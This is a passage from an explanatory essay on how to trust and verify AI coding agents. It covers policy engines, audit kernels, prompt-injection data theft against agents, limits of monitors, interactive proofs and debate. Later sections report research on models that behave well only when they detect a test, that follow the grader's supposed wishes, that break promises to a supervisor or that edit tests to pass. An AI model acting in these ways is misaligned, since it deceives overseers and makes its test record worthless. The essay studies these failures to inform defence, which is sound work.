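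2. The policy engine checks that the key is valid, that this developer may change the payment code and that the task covers these files. It also checks that the agent is the version the auditor approved, that its machine has the latest security updates and that its recent requests look normal.
3. The policy engine applies rules that the auditor helped to write. They let the agent propose a change but require a person to merge it. The engine approves the proposal and logs the decision. The administrator then issues a credential that works for twenty minutes and only on a separate copy of the code.
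4. The administrator closes the connection when the agent finishes, when the twenty minutes are up, when the agent fails to authenticate again, or when a security alert arrives. Merging the patch requires a new request, this time from the developer.

Tidjon and Khomh's model would also require checks while the vendor was still building the agent. The company can seldom make those checks itself, and it has few guidelines for requiring them from the vendor. According to *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), existing security frameworks give limited guidance on training data and the supply of models.

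The version check in the second step is also weaker than it sounds, because a key identifies an account, and the model behind the account can change. If the vendor hosts the model and switches to a cheaper one, the agent's key can stay the same, and the company may have to rely on the vendor to tell it which model is now writing its patches.

### What the models leave undefined

In the trust model, an agent earns trust through trustworthy actions. This is close to circular, because an auditor who doesn't yet know whether the agent is trustworthy needs another way to identify trustworthy actions. Jacovi and Miller avoid this by requiring a stated contract, such as "change no files outside the task". An auditor can check whether the agent has kept it without first defining trustworthiness.

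Principles such as well-being raise a similar problem because there is no agreed way to check them. An auditor could ask the company's developers whether the agent has made their work more pleasant, or study the customers who use the software, and the answers might conflict. A policy engine needs a yes, a no or a number, so somebody has to choose a measure. The system's approval then depends much more on that choice than on the principle.

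Tidjon and Khomh name several verification tools, including VeriDeep, DeepZ, RefineZono and RefinePoly. These can give definite answers, but only to narrow questions. DeepZ, for example, is designed to certify that a neural network is *robust* around a given input, which means that no sufficiently small change to that input, such as faint noise in a photograph, will alter the network's classification. VeriDeep checks much the same property. An auditor could not use either tool to find out whether a patch that passes all its tests also leaks customers' addresses.

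Tidjon and Khomh's models are diagrams of components, without theorems. The diagrams don't imply how often a bad action will get through, and it is hard to say what observation would count against them. Panigrahy and Sharan's result about accurate systems follows from definitions, so a critic has to dispute a premise or a step in the proof.

### The case for them as an audit structure

The models are more useful as a plan for an audit. For each principle and each phase of development, the auditor can ask who checks, by what method, and what happens if the system fails. Twelve principles and, say, five phases give sixty entries to fill in. The auditor may find that nobody examined the security of the training data, which would be easy to miss by only running the finished agent on 300 patches. He may also find principles for which nobody can name a method, and can report that instead of marking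 them as checked.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) formalizes some of this structure. It treats the agent as untrusted and relies on a *kernel*, a program that decides which of the agent's actions to accept and records them. Each agent has a list of the kinds of action it may take and on which targets, and the kernel blocks everything else. An agent that may change the invoice code but only read the tests can't delete a failing test, even if nobody thought to forbid it.

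This *default-deny* rule reverses the effect of an incomplete contract, since an omission now restricts the agent instead of leaving it free. But the kernel also blocks useful actions that nobody foresaw. It can hold risky actions on the list until a person approves them.

The kernel keeps its log as a *Merkle tree*. It computes a short digital fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one remains. Altering any entry would change that last fingerprint. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the kernel supplies at most 14 other fingerprints, since 14 doublings cover 10,000 entries. At 32 bytes each, they come to the 448 bytes that Zhang reports. The kernel took less than 1.3 milliseconds over a typical action, so the overhead is small.

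Zhang states five properties of the kernel, including that nobody can alter the log and that agents stay within their permissions, and sketches a proof of each. The assumptions are explicit, so an auditor can see what the guarantees do not cover. The guarantees hold against the agent, but someone with full control of the machine could stop the kernel and rebuild the log.

### Official guidance for agents in 2026

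Governments have begun to apply the same ideas to AI agents, mainly through identity and narrow permissions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. It also calls for each agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys and certificates, as GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports. If several agents share a key, anyone who steals it can impersonate them all.

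In one of the guidance's scenarios, an organisation checks a customer-support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps using its old clearance to reach sensitive account functions. Checking permissions again at each call would have given the organisation a chance to refuse access.

In another scenario, an agent that installs software updates can write to any part of the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider doesn't belong to the privileged IT group. Security engineers call an agent in this position a *confused deputy*, because someone with little authority gets it to use its greater authority for them. Checking each request doesn't prevent this if the policy engine checks only the agent's identity. The engine must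 also check who gave the instruction and what that person is allowed to do.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, proposes linking agents to the people they act for by building on existing standards such as OAuth, which programs already use to obtain limited access on someone's behalf. It puts the harder questions to the public, including how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. This is a serious problem for default deny, which depends on a list of permitted actions written in advance, because people use agents partly to avoid planning every step.

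The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). By November 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, had released a summary of the responses but had not yet produced a practice guide for agents. It was still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". Work on ordinary networks is much further along, and NIST has built 19 example zero trust architectures with 24 collaborators.

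### When an authorised agent leaves its task

The main difficulty is that a correctly authenticated agent can still act outside its task, which even a perfect identity system would not prevent. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes how this happens on the shared computing clusters that scientists use. In an attack called *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a data file or a tool's output. The agent follows them with valid credentials and all its user's permissions, so it is authorized to open every file it opens. It can even send stolen data out in encrypted messages to its own language model, because the cluster must allow messages to the model for the agent to work.

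Li and colleagues therefore compare what an agent does with what its task requires. They call this *behavioural attestation*. Attestation is signed evidence about a system that someone else can verify. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile that specifies which files it may read, which tools and network addresses it may use, and how much data it may send. Software on each machine monitors the agent's operations and sends signed reports to a central verifier. AEGIS slows the agent down for a minor violation, withdraws access to files or suspends the job for a more serious one, and ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials for the worst.

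In tests with four classes of attack, the profiles alone detected 75% of attacks. Adding *signatures*, which are patterns from known attacks, raised the figure to 100%, with no false alarms on the harmless workflows that Li and colleagues tested. But they point out that attackers can evade signatures by disguising an attack, so the 100% rate on known attacks is weak evidence of how well the system would detect new ones. Another weakness is that the system collected evidence at one-second intervals, which gives an agent enough time to send out a password before anything stops it. NIST's enforcement point, by contrast, holds a request until the policy engine has decided.

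The profile also has to be correct. A user can write it by hand or adapt a template, or a language model can infer it from a description of the task. Inference saves the user work, but if the model wrongly includes a folder of customer records, every later check will let the agent read them. The verifier, like any policy engine, must work correctly too.

A coding agent that an attacker has induced to write a security hole may not need to violate its profile, although Li and colleagues expect a hijacked agent to do so eventually, for example by reading another project's files. The agent can put the hole in the invoice code that the developer asked it to change, using its normal tools and without contacting anyone. Each request complies with the policy and the log is accurate, so someone has to examine the patch itself to find the hole.

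## Zero trust as proof of each answer

A policy engine can confirm that an agent had permission to change the invoice code, but not that the change is right. A stricter kind of zero trust requires the agent to prove each claim it makes about a patch, such as "this function adds up the invoice correctly". The developer rejects any claim the agent can't prove. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. It protects against false claims even if the agent is often wrong or isn't trying to be right.

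### Planning for the worst agent

The developer's half-hour check, which catches 90% of bad patches, was worth the time when 2% of patches were bad. If every patch is bad, one in ten gets through and takes 99 hours to repair, so she loses an average of 0.1 × 99 + 0.5 = 10.4 hours per patch.

Even this may be optimistic, because the 90% is an average over the bad patches she has met so far. An attacker who controls the agent and knows what she looks for can have it write only the kind of bad patch she misses. She would then catch none of them and lose 99.5 hours per patch.

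She would do better with a check whose chance of catching a false claim doesn't depend on which false claim the agent makes. Suppose one round of checking lets any false claim through at most half the time. Catching half is much worse than catching 90%, but she can repeat the check. The chance that a false claim passes ten independent rounds is at most 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If every patch is bad, her expected loss is at most 99/1,024, or about 0.1 hours per patch, not counting the time spent checking. She no longer has to compare a failure rate with Coleman's threshold, because she has already assumed that every patch is bad.

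True claims take longer to check because they have to pass all ten rounds, while a false claim survives at most two on average. A good patch saves her an hour, so ten rounds are worthwhile only if each takes less than six minutes.

### Provers and verifiers

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs in the 1980s, and László Babai proposed a similar definition. As *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) restates the idea, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The verifier must work in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Both may make random choices. After they exchange messages, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The protocol must meet two conditions.

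- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it, always or almost always.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept it, except with a small probability s, the *soundness error*.

The main change from the probability model is that soundness covers every prover and every false claim, so the soundness error, unlike a failure rate, already accounts for the hardest task and the most deceptive agent. If a vendor switches to a cheaper model without notice, the agent may prove fewer of its claims, but the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim stays below the same limit.

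The verifier must also do less work than the prover, or the developer might as well do the whole task herself. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verified computation, includes this requirement in its definition of the problem.

### A certificate for one answer

In the simplest protocols, the prover sends one message and the verifier sends nothing back. The message is a *certificate*, which is finite evidence a procedure can check in finite time. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a certificate to reading a proof in a book.

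*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the prover claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. It sends 1 and −1 as its certificate, and the verifier makes two checks.

1. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.
2. 53 divides both numbers, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.

The first check shows that no common divisor is larger than 53, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference, which is 53. The second check shows that 53 is a common divisor.

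The protocol is complete because a suitable pair of whole numbers exists for any two positive integers, and the extended Euclidean algorithm finds it. It is also sound. If the prover claims 51, the second check fails. If it claims 1, which divides both numbers, it needs whole numbers a and b with 212a + 159b = 1. But the left side is always a multiple of 53, so no such numbers exist, however powerful the prover is. The soundness error is therefore zero. The verifier needs only two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, and it doesn't need to know how the prover found its answer.

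### Random challenges

Some claims have no short certificate, or none that anyone knows how to find. Random questions can help check such claims. For example, if an agent claims that a large table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B, Freivalds' check tests the claim without multiplying A by B.

1. The agent hands over C and can no longer change it.
2. The verifier picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, one for each column of C.
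3. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. It accepts if the two agree.

If C is right, the two results always agree. If C has a wrong entry, switching the value in r for that entry's column between 0 and 1, with the rest of r fixed, changes the gap between the two results in that entry's row. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so the check catches the error at least half the time. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs a billion multiplications and one check needs about three million.

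Ten checks reduce the risk to 1 in 1,024 only if each uses a fresh random list. If the verifier reuses the same list, the ten checks catch no more than one would, and up to half of all false claims get through. In the running example, that would raise the expected loss per bad patch from 0.1 hours to almost 50. If the agent can predict the list, it can put its error in a column where r is 0 and pass every time. Similarly, ten human reviewers who share one checklist will tend to miss the same faults.

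Randomness also makes interaction useful. If the verifier made no random choices, the prover could work out every question in advance and send all the answers at once as a certificate. With random choices, a verifier can check answers to any problem that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. Adi Shamir proved this result, which is written as IP = PSPACE. *iSMC* (2026) puts interactive certification to practical use in model checking, a way of testing whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state.

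A coding agent might use such methods to prove that it ran the company's test suite on a patch and that every test passed, so the developer would not have to run the tests again. But as Woodcock and colleagues explain, proving that a computer carried out a given computation does not prove that it was the right computation. The agent's proof would not show that the tests cover what matters. The 2022 survey also found that most tools could handle only fairly small computations, mainly because producing proofs took so much computing power.

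### Models trained to prove their answers

A language model can give a correct answer without being able to prove it. Amit and colleagues therefore train *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then try to prove it to a fixed verifier that a person has written and analysed. They measure a model's *verifiability*, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to an input drawn from some distribution.

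Soundness is a property of the verifier and covers every input and every prover, whereas verifiability is a property of the model and holds only on average. Verifiability can therefore fall if the developer starts asking a different kind of question. She would then receive more answers without valid proofs, but not more false answers that pass verification. A model with verifiability β gives correct answers with probability at least β − s, where s is the soundness error.

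The experiments used the greatest-common-divisor protocol. Amit and colleagues trained small models (6.3 million parameters) on pairs of integers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reward for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
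| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The second model's verifier would reject about 40% of answers, nearly all of them correct. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, and a developer who insisted on proofs would discard many correct answers. The intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm prevented most of these mistaken rejections. Rewarding accepted proofs also helped, but the run took more than a month. This method also needs a model that can already prove some of its answers, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

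The task is tiny, and each new skill requires its own verifier and, so far, its own model. Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a widely used way to train language models, as an implementation of their reward method. But a user gets the soundness guarantee only if she runs a sound verifier on the answer she receives, even if the model's answers were checked during training.

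*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) considers a case where nobody can write the verifier. A powerful AI system, the prover, writes code, and a weaker, trusted system, the verifier, must decide whether the code meets its specification. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the specification is partly in ordinary language and that nobody can practically formalize it, so the verifier learns from labelled examples how to question the prover.

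Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish two goals for this training. Minimising the *expected loss* gives a verifier that is usually right on new code, even if the prover could fool it with some bad program. Minimising the *worst-case loss* aims for a verifier that is unlikely to be fooled by any program. The second goal corresponds to soundness, but researchers can measure the worst case only among the training examples. Hammond and Adam-Day also show that in some earlier prover–verifier games, the players can reach an equilibrium without producing a valid proof system. A learned verifier can handle vaguer claims than a fixed one, but users must then estimate its soundness, as they previously had to estimate the agent's reliability.

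### Debate and the single prover

Often only a person can judge whether part of an answer is good. Researchers represent human judgment as an *oracle*, which answers questions but has workings nobody can inspect. The general theorem about interactive proofs does not extend to computations that consult an oracle, because the theorem's protocols need a full mathematical description of every step.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems defend opposing claims before a human judge. If one lies about a step, the other can point it out, and the judge has to settle only that step. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a later result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who proved that under suitable assumptions a constant number of human judgments is enough to check any polynomial-time computation.

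But debate needs a capable and willing opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi objected that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Debate also relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold. For instance, a dishonest debater might build a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

Chen and colleagues use a single prover instead. Their proofs are *doubly efficient*, meaning an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less. The verifier also asks the human far fewer questions than the full computation would. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no such method can work for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is *ε-robust*, meaning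 its output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

One of their protocols works roughly as follows.

1. The prover lists every question that the computation puts to the human, along with the answers. It sends the top fingerprint of a Merkle tree built on this list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. It proves that the computation, run with these answers, gives the claimed output.
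3. The verifier picks entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts those questions to the human and compares the answers.

Suppose the computation uses 10,000 human judgments and tolerates errors in 5% of them. To change the output, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 500. Each random check has more than a 5% chance of finding a false answer, so 59 checks will find one at least 95% of the time, and 135 will do so 99.9% of the time. The same numbers of checks are enough for a million judgments. This protocol is an *argument* rather than a proof, because its soundness holds only against provers that run in polynomial time and so can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against provers with unlimited computing power, but these need more rounds and, when later questions depend on earlier answers, more human judgments.

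The guarantee requires only the human to be truthful, which is an advantage over debate. But robustness is a strong assumption for security work. A patch is unsafe if a single line is unsafe, so one false answer among 10,000 can reverse the verdict, and 135 random checks would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. Chen and colleagues' example of a legal contract in which every passage must be correct seems to have the same problem.

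They reply that human judgment is unreliable anyway, so a result that depends on every answer means little. They suggest adding redundancy, such as taking the majority view of several people. This protects against scattered mistakes but would not make the security check robust, because a dishonest prover could falsify three of five votes on the one bad line. Debate handles this case better if the opponent can find that line.

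They also study oracles that follow a low-degree polynomial, a kind of formula for which one random query can be enough to reveal a false set of answers, with no need for robustness. This may suit databases, which one can encode in that form, but nobody has such a formula for a reviewer's judgment.

### When the verifier is a person

The debate and single-prover protocols use human judgments to define what is correct, but a reviewer checking a patch can make a mistake. In 2025 Baotong Zhang and João Sedoc described a person questioning a language model as an interactive proof, with the person as verifier. The central condition, as Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) summarise it in *Trust but Verify*, is an *effective verifier*, who can confirm valid replies and recognise errors within T rounds, a limit set by fatigue. Checking one step must therefore be much easier than producing the whole argument.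 If a false claim survives each round with probability q, it survives all T rounds with probability at most q^T, and the chance of failing to accept a true claim also shrinks with every round.

That version assumed independent rounds and a verifier who met this condition. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, published in September, allow the person to err. Let c be a lower bound on the probability that she carries out a check correctly, and q the most often that a false claim can pass a check done correctly. Assuming the worst, that every botched check lets the claim through, a false claim passes a round with probability at most

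1 − c(1 − q).

The claim fails if it fails any check, so the guaranteed probability that a true claim passes n rounds is only cⁿ, even if the AI system always replies adequately. The limits for q = 0.5 and c = 0.95 are as follows.

| Rounds | False claim accepted, flawless checker | False claim accepted, c = 0.95 | True claim accepted, c = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 50% | at most 52.5% | at least 95% |
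| 5 | at most 3.1% | at most 4.0% | at least 77% |
| 10 | at most 0.10% | at most 0.16% | at least 60% |

Human error barely weakens the protection against false claims, but it can make the developer reject up to 40% of good patches after ten rounds. Adding rounds reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so the limit on false acceptances sets a minimum number of rounds and the limit on false rejections sets a maximum. Sometimes the minimum exceeds the maximum, and no number of rounds meets both limits. To accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones, the developer needs five rounds and must carry out each check correctly about 98% of the time.

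Zhang and colleagues also remove the need for independent rounds. An evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by the reciprocal of that round's limit, which is about 1.9 with the numbers above. A verifier who wants at most a 1 in 20 chance of accepting a false claim accepts when the score reaches 20. The score of a false claim cannot rise on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This works only if each round's limit holds whatever happened in earlier rounds. The reviewer may follow up on suspicious replies, as long as she keeps mixing in random checks with a known chance of finding an error.

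They illustrate this with a conference schedule that must satisfy a list of requirements, such as not putting one speaker in two rooms at once. The organiser checks requirements at random. If one of 100 requirements is violated and she carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass more than 300 checks to limit her chance of wrongly accepting it to 5%. At that reliability, a valid schedule is guaranteed only a 12% chance of passing even 20 checks. Random checking works much better when a false claim fails many of the possible checks instead of only one.

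Splitting a review into small checks can help if each is much easier than checking everything at once. In a worked example, a person either multiplies two matrices directly or performs five Freivalds checks, which take the same total effort. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 6.2% for direct multiplication and 3.3% for the five checks, against a target of 5%. But Zhang and colleagues chose the mental effort figures themselves, and direct multiplication would also meet the target if it were half as demanding as they assumed.

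No people took part in the study, so c remains unknown for real reviewers. It would also be hard to measure, because the bound has to hold even against an agent that presents accurate evidence in a deliberately confusing way, and an average success rate with cooperative agents doesn't establish that.

### Language models as verifiers

Sedoc and colleagues tested the same structure in May 2026 with language models as both prover and verifier. The prover chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and supported it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier could accept, reject, or challenge the weakest claim, usually for up to 12 turns. They judged success by whether answers that the verifier accepted and the prover never changed were right more often than the rest.

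One test used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With GPT-5.4 as prover and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, 97.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 62.8% of the others. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 84.2% and 52.2%. Zhang and colleagues later reported 93.5% and 51.1% for the Claude pair, so the accuracy of its accepted answers is uncertain. A simpler method did about as well, though it took more calls to the model. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, its answers were unanimous on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those unanimous answers were correct.

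Acceptance was not a useful signal for Sonnet and Haiku on 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the accepted answers, 15.2% were correct, compared with 22.3% of the others, though the difference could be chance, since the confidence interval just includes zero. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged answers it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. Acceptance was a useful signal on the same questions for a more capable pair, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 59.0% of accepted answers correct, compared with 31.0% of the rest.

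Zhang and colleagues added a test closer to soundness, telling Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 12. When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be chance. If bad patches got through at this higher rate, the developer would lose about nine hours per bad patch, nearly as much as with her original 90% check. These figures cover only two ways of lying. Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees do not transfer to language models, which can miss errors and reject sound arguments.

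### Claims that are precise enough to prove

Soundness applies to a stated claim, and much of what a developer wants from a patch is hard to state. She can define exactly what it means for an invoice total to equal the sum of its lines, but not what it means for code to be easy for the next engineer to maintain. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, preferences and contested judgments from their guarantees. They also exclude questions about how a program behaves on every input, which include much of what she might ask about software, although a formal proof is possible for some programs.

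Even a precise claim may be the wrong one to prove. Suppose the developer asks for correct dates on invoices, and the agent proves that every invoice now carries a valid calendar date. That proof can be valid even if every invoice shows the wrong month. The verifier can't detect the error because nobody gave it the claim the developer cared about.

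## Whether good behaviour in tests and use warrants trust

An agent can prove only claims that someone has stated precisely. The developer and the auditor rely on its record for everything else they want from it. They can count the patches that worked in the auditor's trial and in the developer's own use, but people disagree about how much trust that count warrants.

On one view, a long clean record warrants trust if the tasks were a fair sample of real work, because an agent that fails often in use would then have failed in the trial too. Jacovi and Miller's extrinsic trust depends on this reasoning, and so does the auditor's rule that n clean patches put the failure rate below about 3/n.

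On the opposing view, no record can distinguish a trustworthy agent from one that behaves well only when doing so serves its interests. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a coworker who cooperates only for fear of a powerful manager. That coworker's record would show nothing wrong until the manager left.

### Two agents with the same record

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, formalises the core of the second view. An agent's *policy* assigns probabilities to its possible actions, given the interaction so far and any further information z. Some of that information may correlate with being in a test, such as a standard phrase in the instructions. An agent is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a signal, even if it doesn't understand what a test is. The paper's theorem has three assumptions.

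1. The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The policies that the agent might have include some that depend on z.
3. Two of these policies, θ and θ′, agree in every tested interaction but differ in others.

Any set of test results D is then equally probable under both policies, so P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′). By Bayes' theorem, the evaluator's odds after seeing the results are

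P(θ | D) / P(θ′ | D) = P(θ) / P(θ′),

which are the odds he started with. Santos-Grueiro calls this *normative indistinguishability*.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on the third assumption. Finite tests always leave something untested, but this alone need not undermine trust in a clean record. If the tests are a random sample of real tasks, an agent that fails on 5% of real tasks will fail on about 5% of the tests. The signal breaks this link because it allows the agent to do the same task well in a test and badly in use. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell tests from use, and whether it acts on the difference.

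Suppose the auditor thinks his agent is one of three kinds. A sound agent rarely fails, a careless one often fails in both tests and use, and a conditional one often fails only in use.

| Kind of agent | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in use | Probability before the trial | Probability after 300 clean patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.1% | 0.1% | 60% | 85.7% |
| Careless | 5% | 5% | 30% | Almost 0 |
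| Conditional | 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 14.3% |

The trial nearly ruled out the careless agent and lowered the expected failure rate in use from about 2.1% to 0.8%. But it also made the conditional agent more probable. The odds that the agent is sound rather than conditional are still six to one, and further tests of the same kind will not change them or lower the expected failure rate below 0.8%.

That meets the developer's threshold of 1%. If the auditor had started with 50% for the sound agent and 20% for the conditional one, the expected rate would not have fallen below 1.5%, and no number of clean patches would have satisfied her. A clean record can therefore justify relying on the agent only if there is some other reason to think that conditional agents are rare.

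Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, the bridge always has guardrails. In use, it has them half the time. One policy always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the first policy failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Collecting more test data didn't help because all the tests had guardrails. The shortcut was fatal nearly every time the guardrails were missing, so one or two tests without them would almost certainly have exposed it.

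In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in real use. The model did so on every new prompt. Training took about 1,500 examples and a single graphics processor, which shows that such a policy is easy to create on purpose, but not that ordinary training creates one.

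The policy was also brittle. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. The paper describes the resulting 84-percentage-point gap as a difference in the policy selected, but about four fifths of the misses were outputs with no valid label. In the reworded evaluations, the model never gave the label for real use.

### Agents that follow the grader

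Whether training produces conditional agents by accident is an empirical question. Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

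In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what the model believed. They did this in three steps.

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behaviour and another party wants the opposite. A second set reverses the two preferences.
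2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what each party prefers and never show a model acting on it, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did. The more closely behaviour followed the grader's supposed wishes, the more *reward-seeking* the model.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised the statement as a test. The opposing party also matters because, in early trials without one, models sometimes inferred that users must like whatever the grader liked.

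Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified that party in most cases, though a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Most of the preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

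Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An auditor who tested the late checkpoint while it believed that honesty was being graded would have found it more honest than the early one, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on that belief. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify a report, the belief again made little difference to the early checkpoint's honesty and a large difference to the late one's.

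Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen a model's tendency to shift towards what the grader prefers. Two models trained by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On a simple choice of coding style, one shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without this training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 without the training.

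These results are evidence that conditional agents can arise in practice, but they don't establish how common such agents are among products. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that developers normally add. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their method repeatedly before it worked reliably, so if it finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the documents may simply have failed to change the model's beliefs.

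### Whether models recognise tests

A conditional agent needs some sign that it is in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family.

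These models were answering a direct question, so the study doesn't establish that they would raise it themselves or act on the answer. Its transcripts of real use also came from public collections, which may differ from what any one company's agent encounters.

Studies differ on where the ability comes from. Chaudhary and colleagues found in 2025 that it grows with a model's size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, attributes it mainly to *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. If instruction tuning is the main cause, an auditor can't avoid the problem by choosing a smaller model.

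A person cannot reliably tell whether a model suspects a test by reading its reasoning. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open models. At the best layer of each model, the detector separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it suspected a test. The internal signal correlated only weakly with whether a response contained such a sign (below 0.19 in every model). The real prompts were ordinary conversations and the tests were benchmark questions, so the detectors may partly have picked up differences in subject or style.

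Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values skew their answers, and found that telling a model it was being evaluated greatly reduced the bias in almost all cases. However, telling a model this may work as a request to be careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that awareness of a test significantly affected safety-related behaviour, but the effect differed between models.

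Knecht and colleagues found that stating that they are in a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports this result alongside Nayan and colleagues' finding that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. The findings are compatible, because a model may act on a recognition it never states, but they mean that a high recognition score is weak evidence that an agent is conditional.

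### How far better evidence narrows the gap

The indistinguishability theorem requires the two agents to match in every test. In practice, a conditional agent may sometimes mistake a test for real use, and will then behave as it would in use. Suppose it makes this mistake in a share m of tests, and that it fails at rate r whenever it takes a task to be real. It then fails in the trial at a rate of about m × r, even if it never fails in tests that it recognises. If n tests are all clean, the auditor can be 95% confident that

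r < 3 / (n × m).

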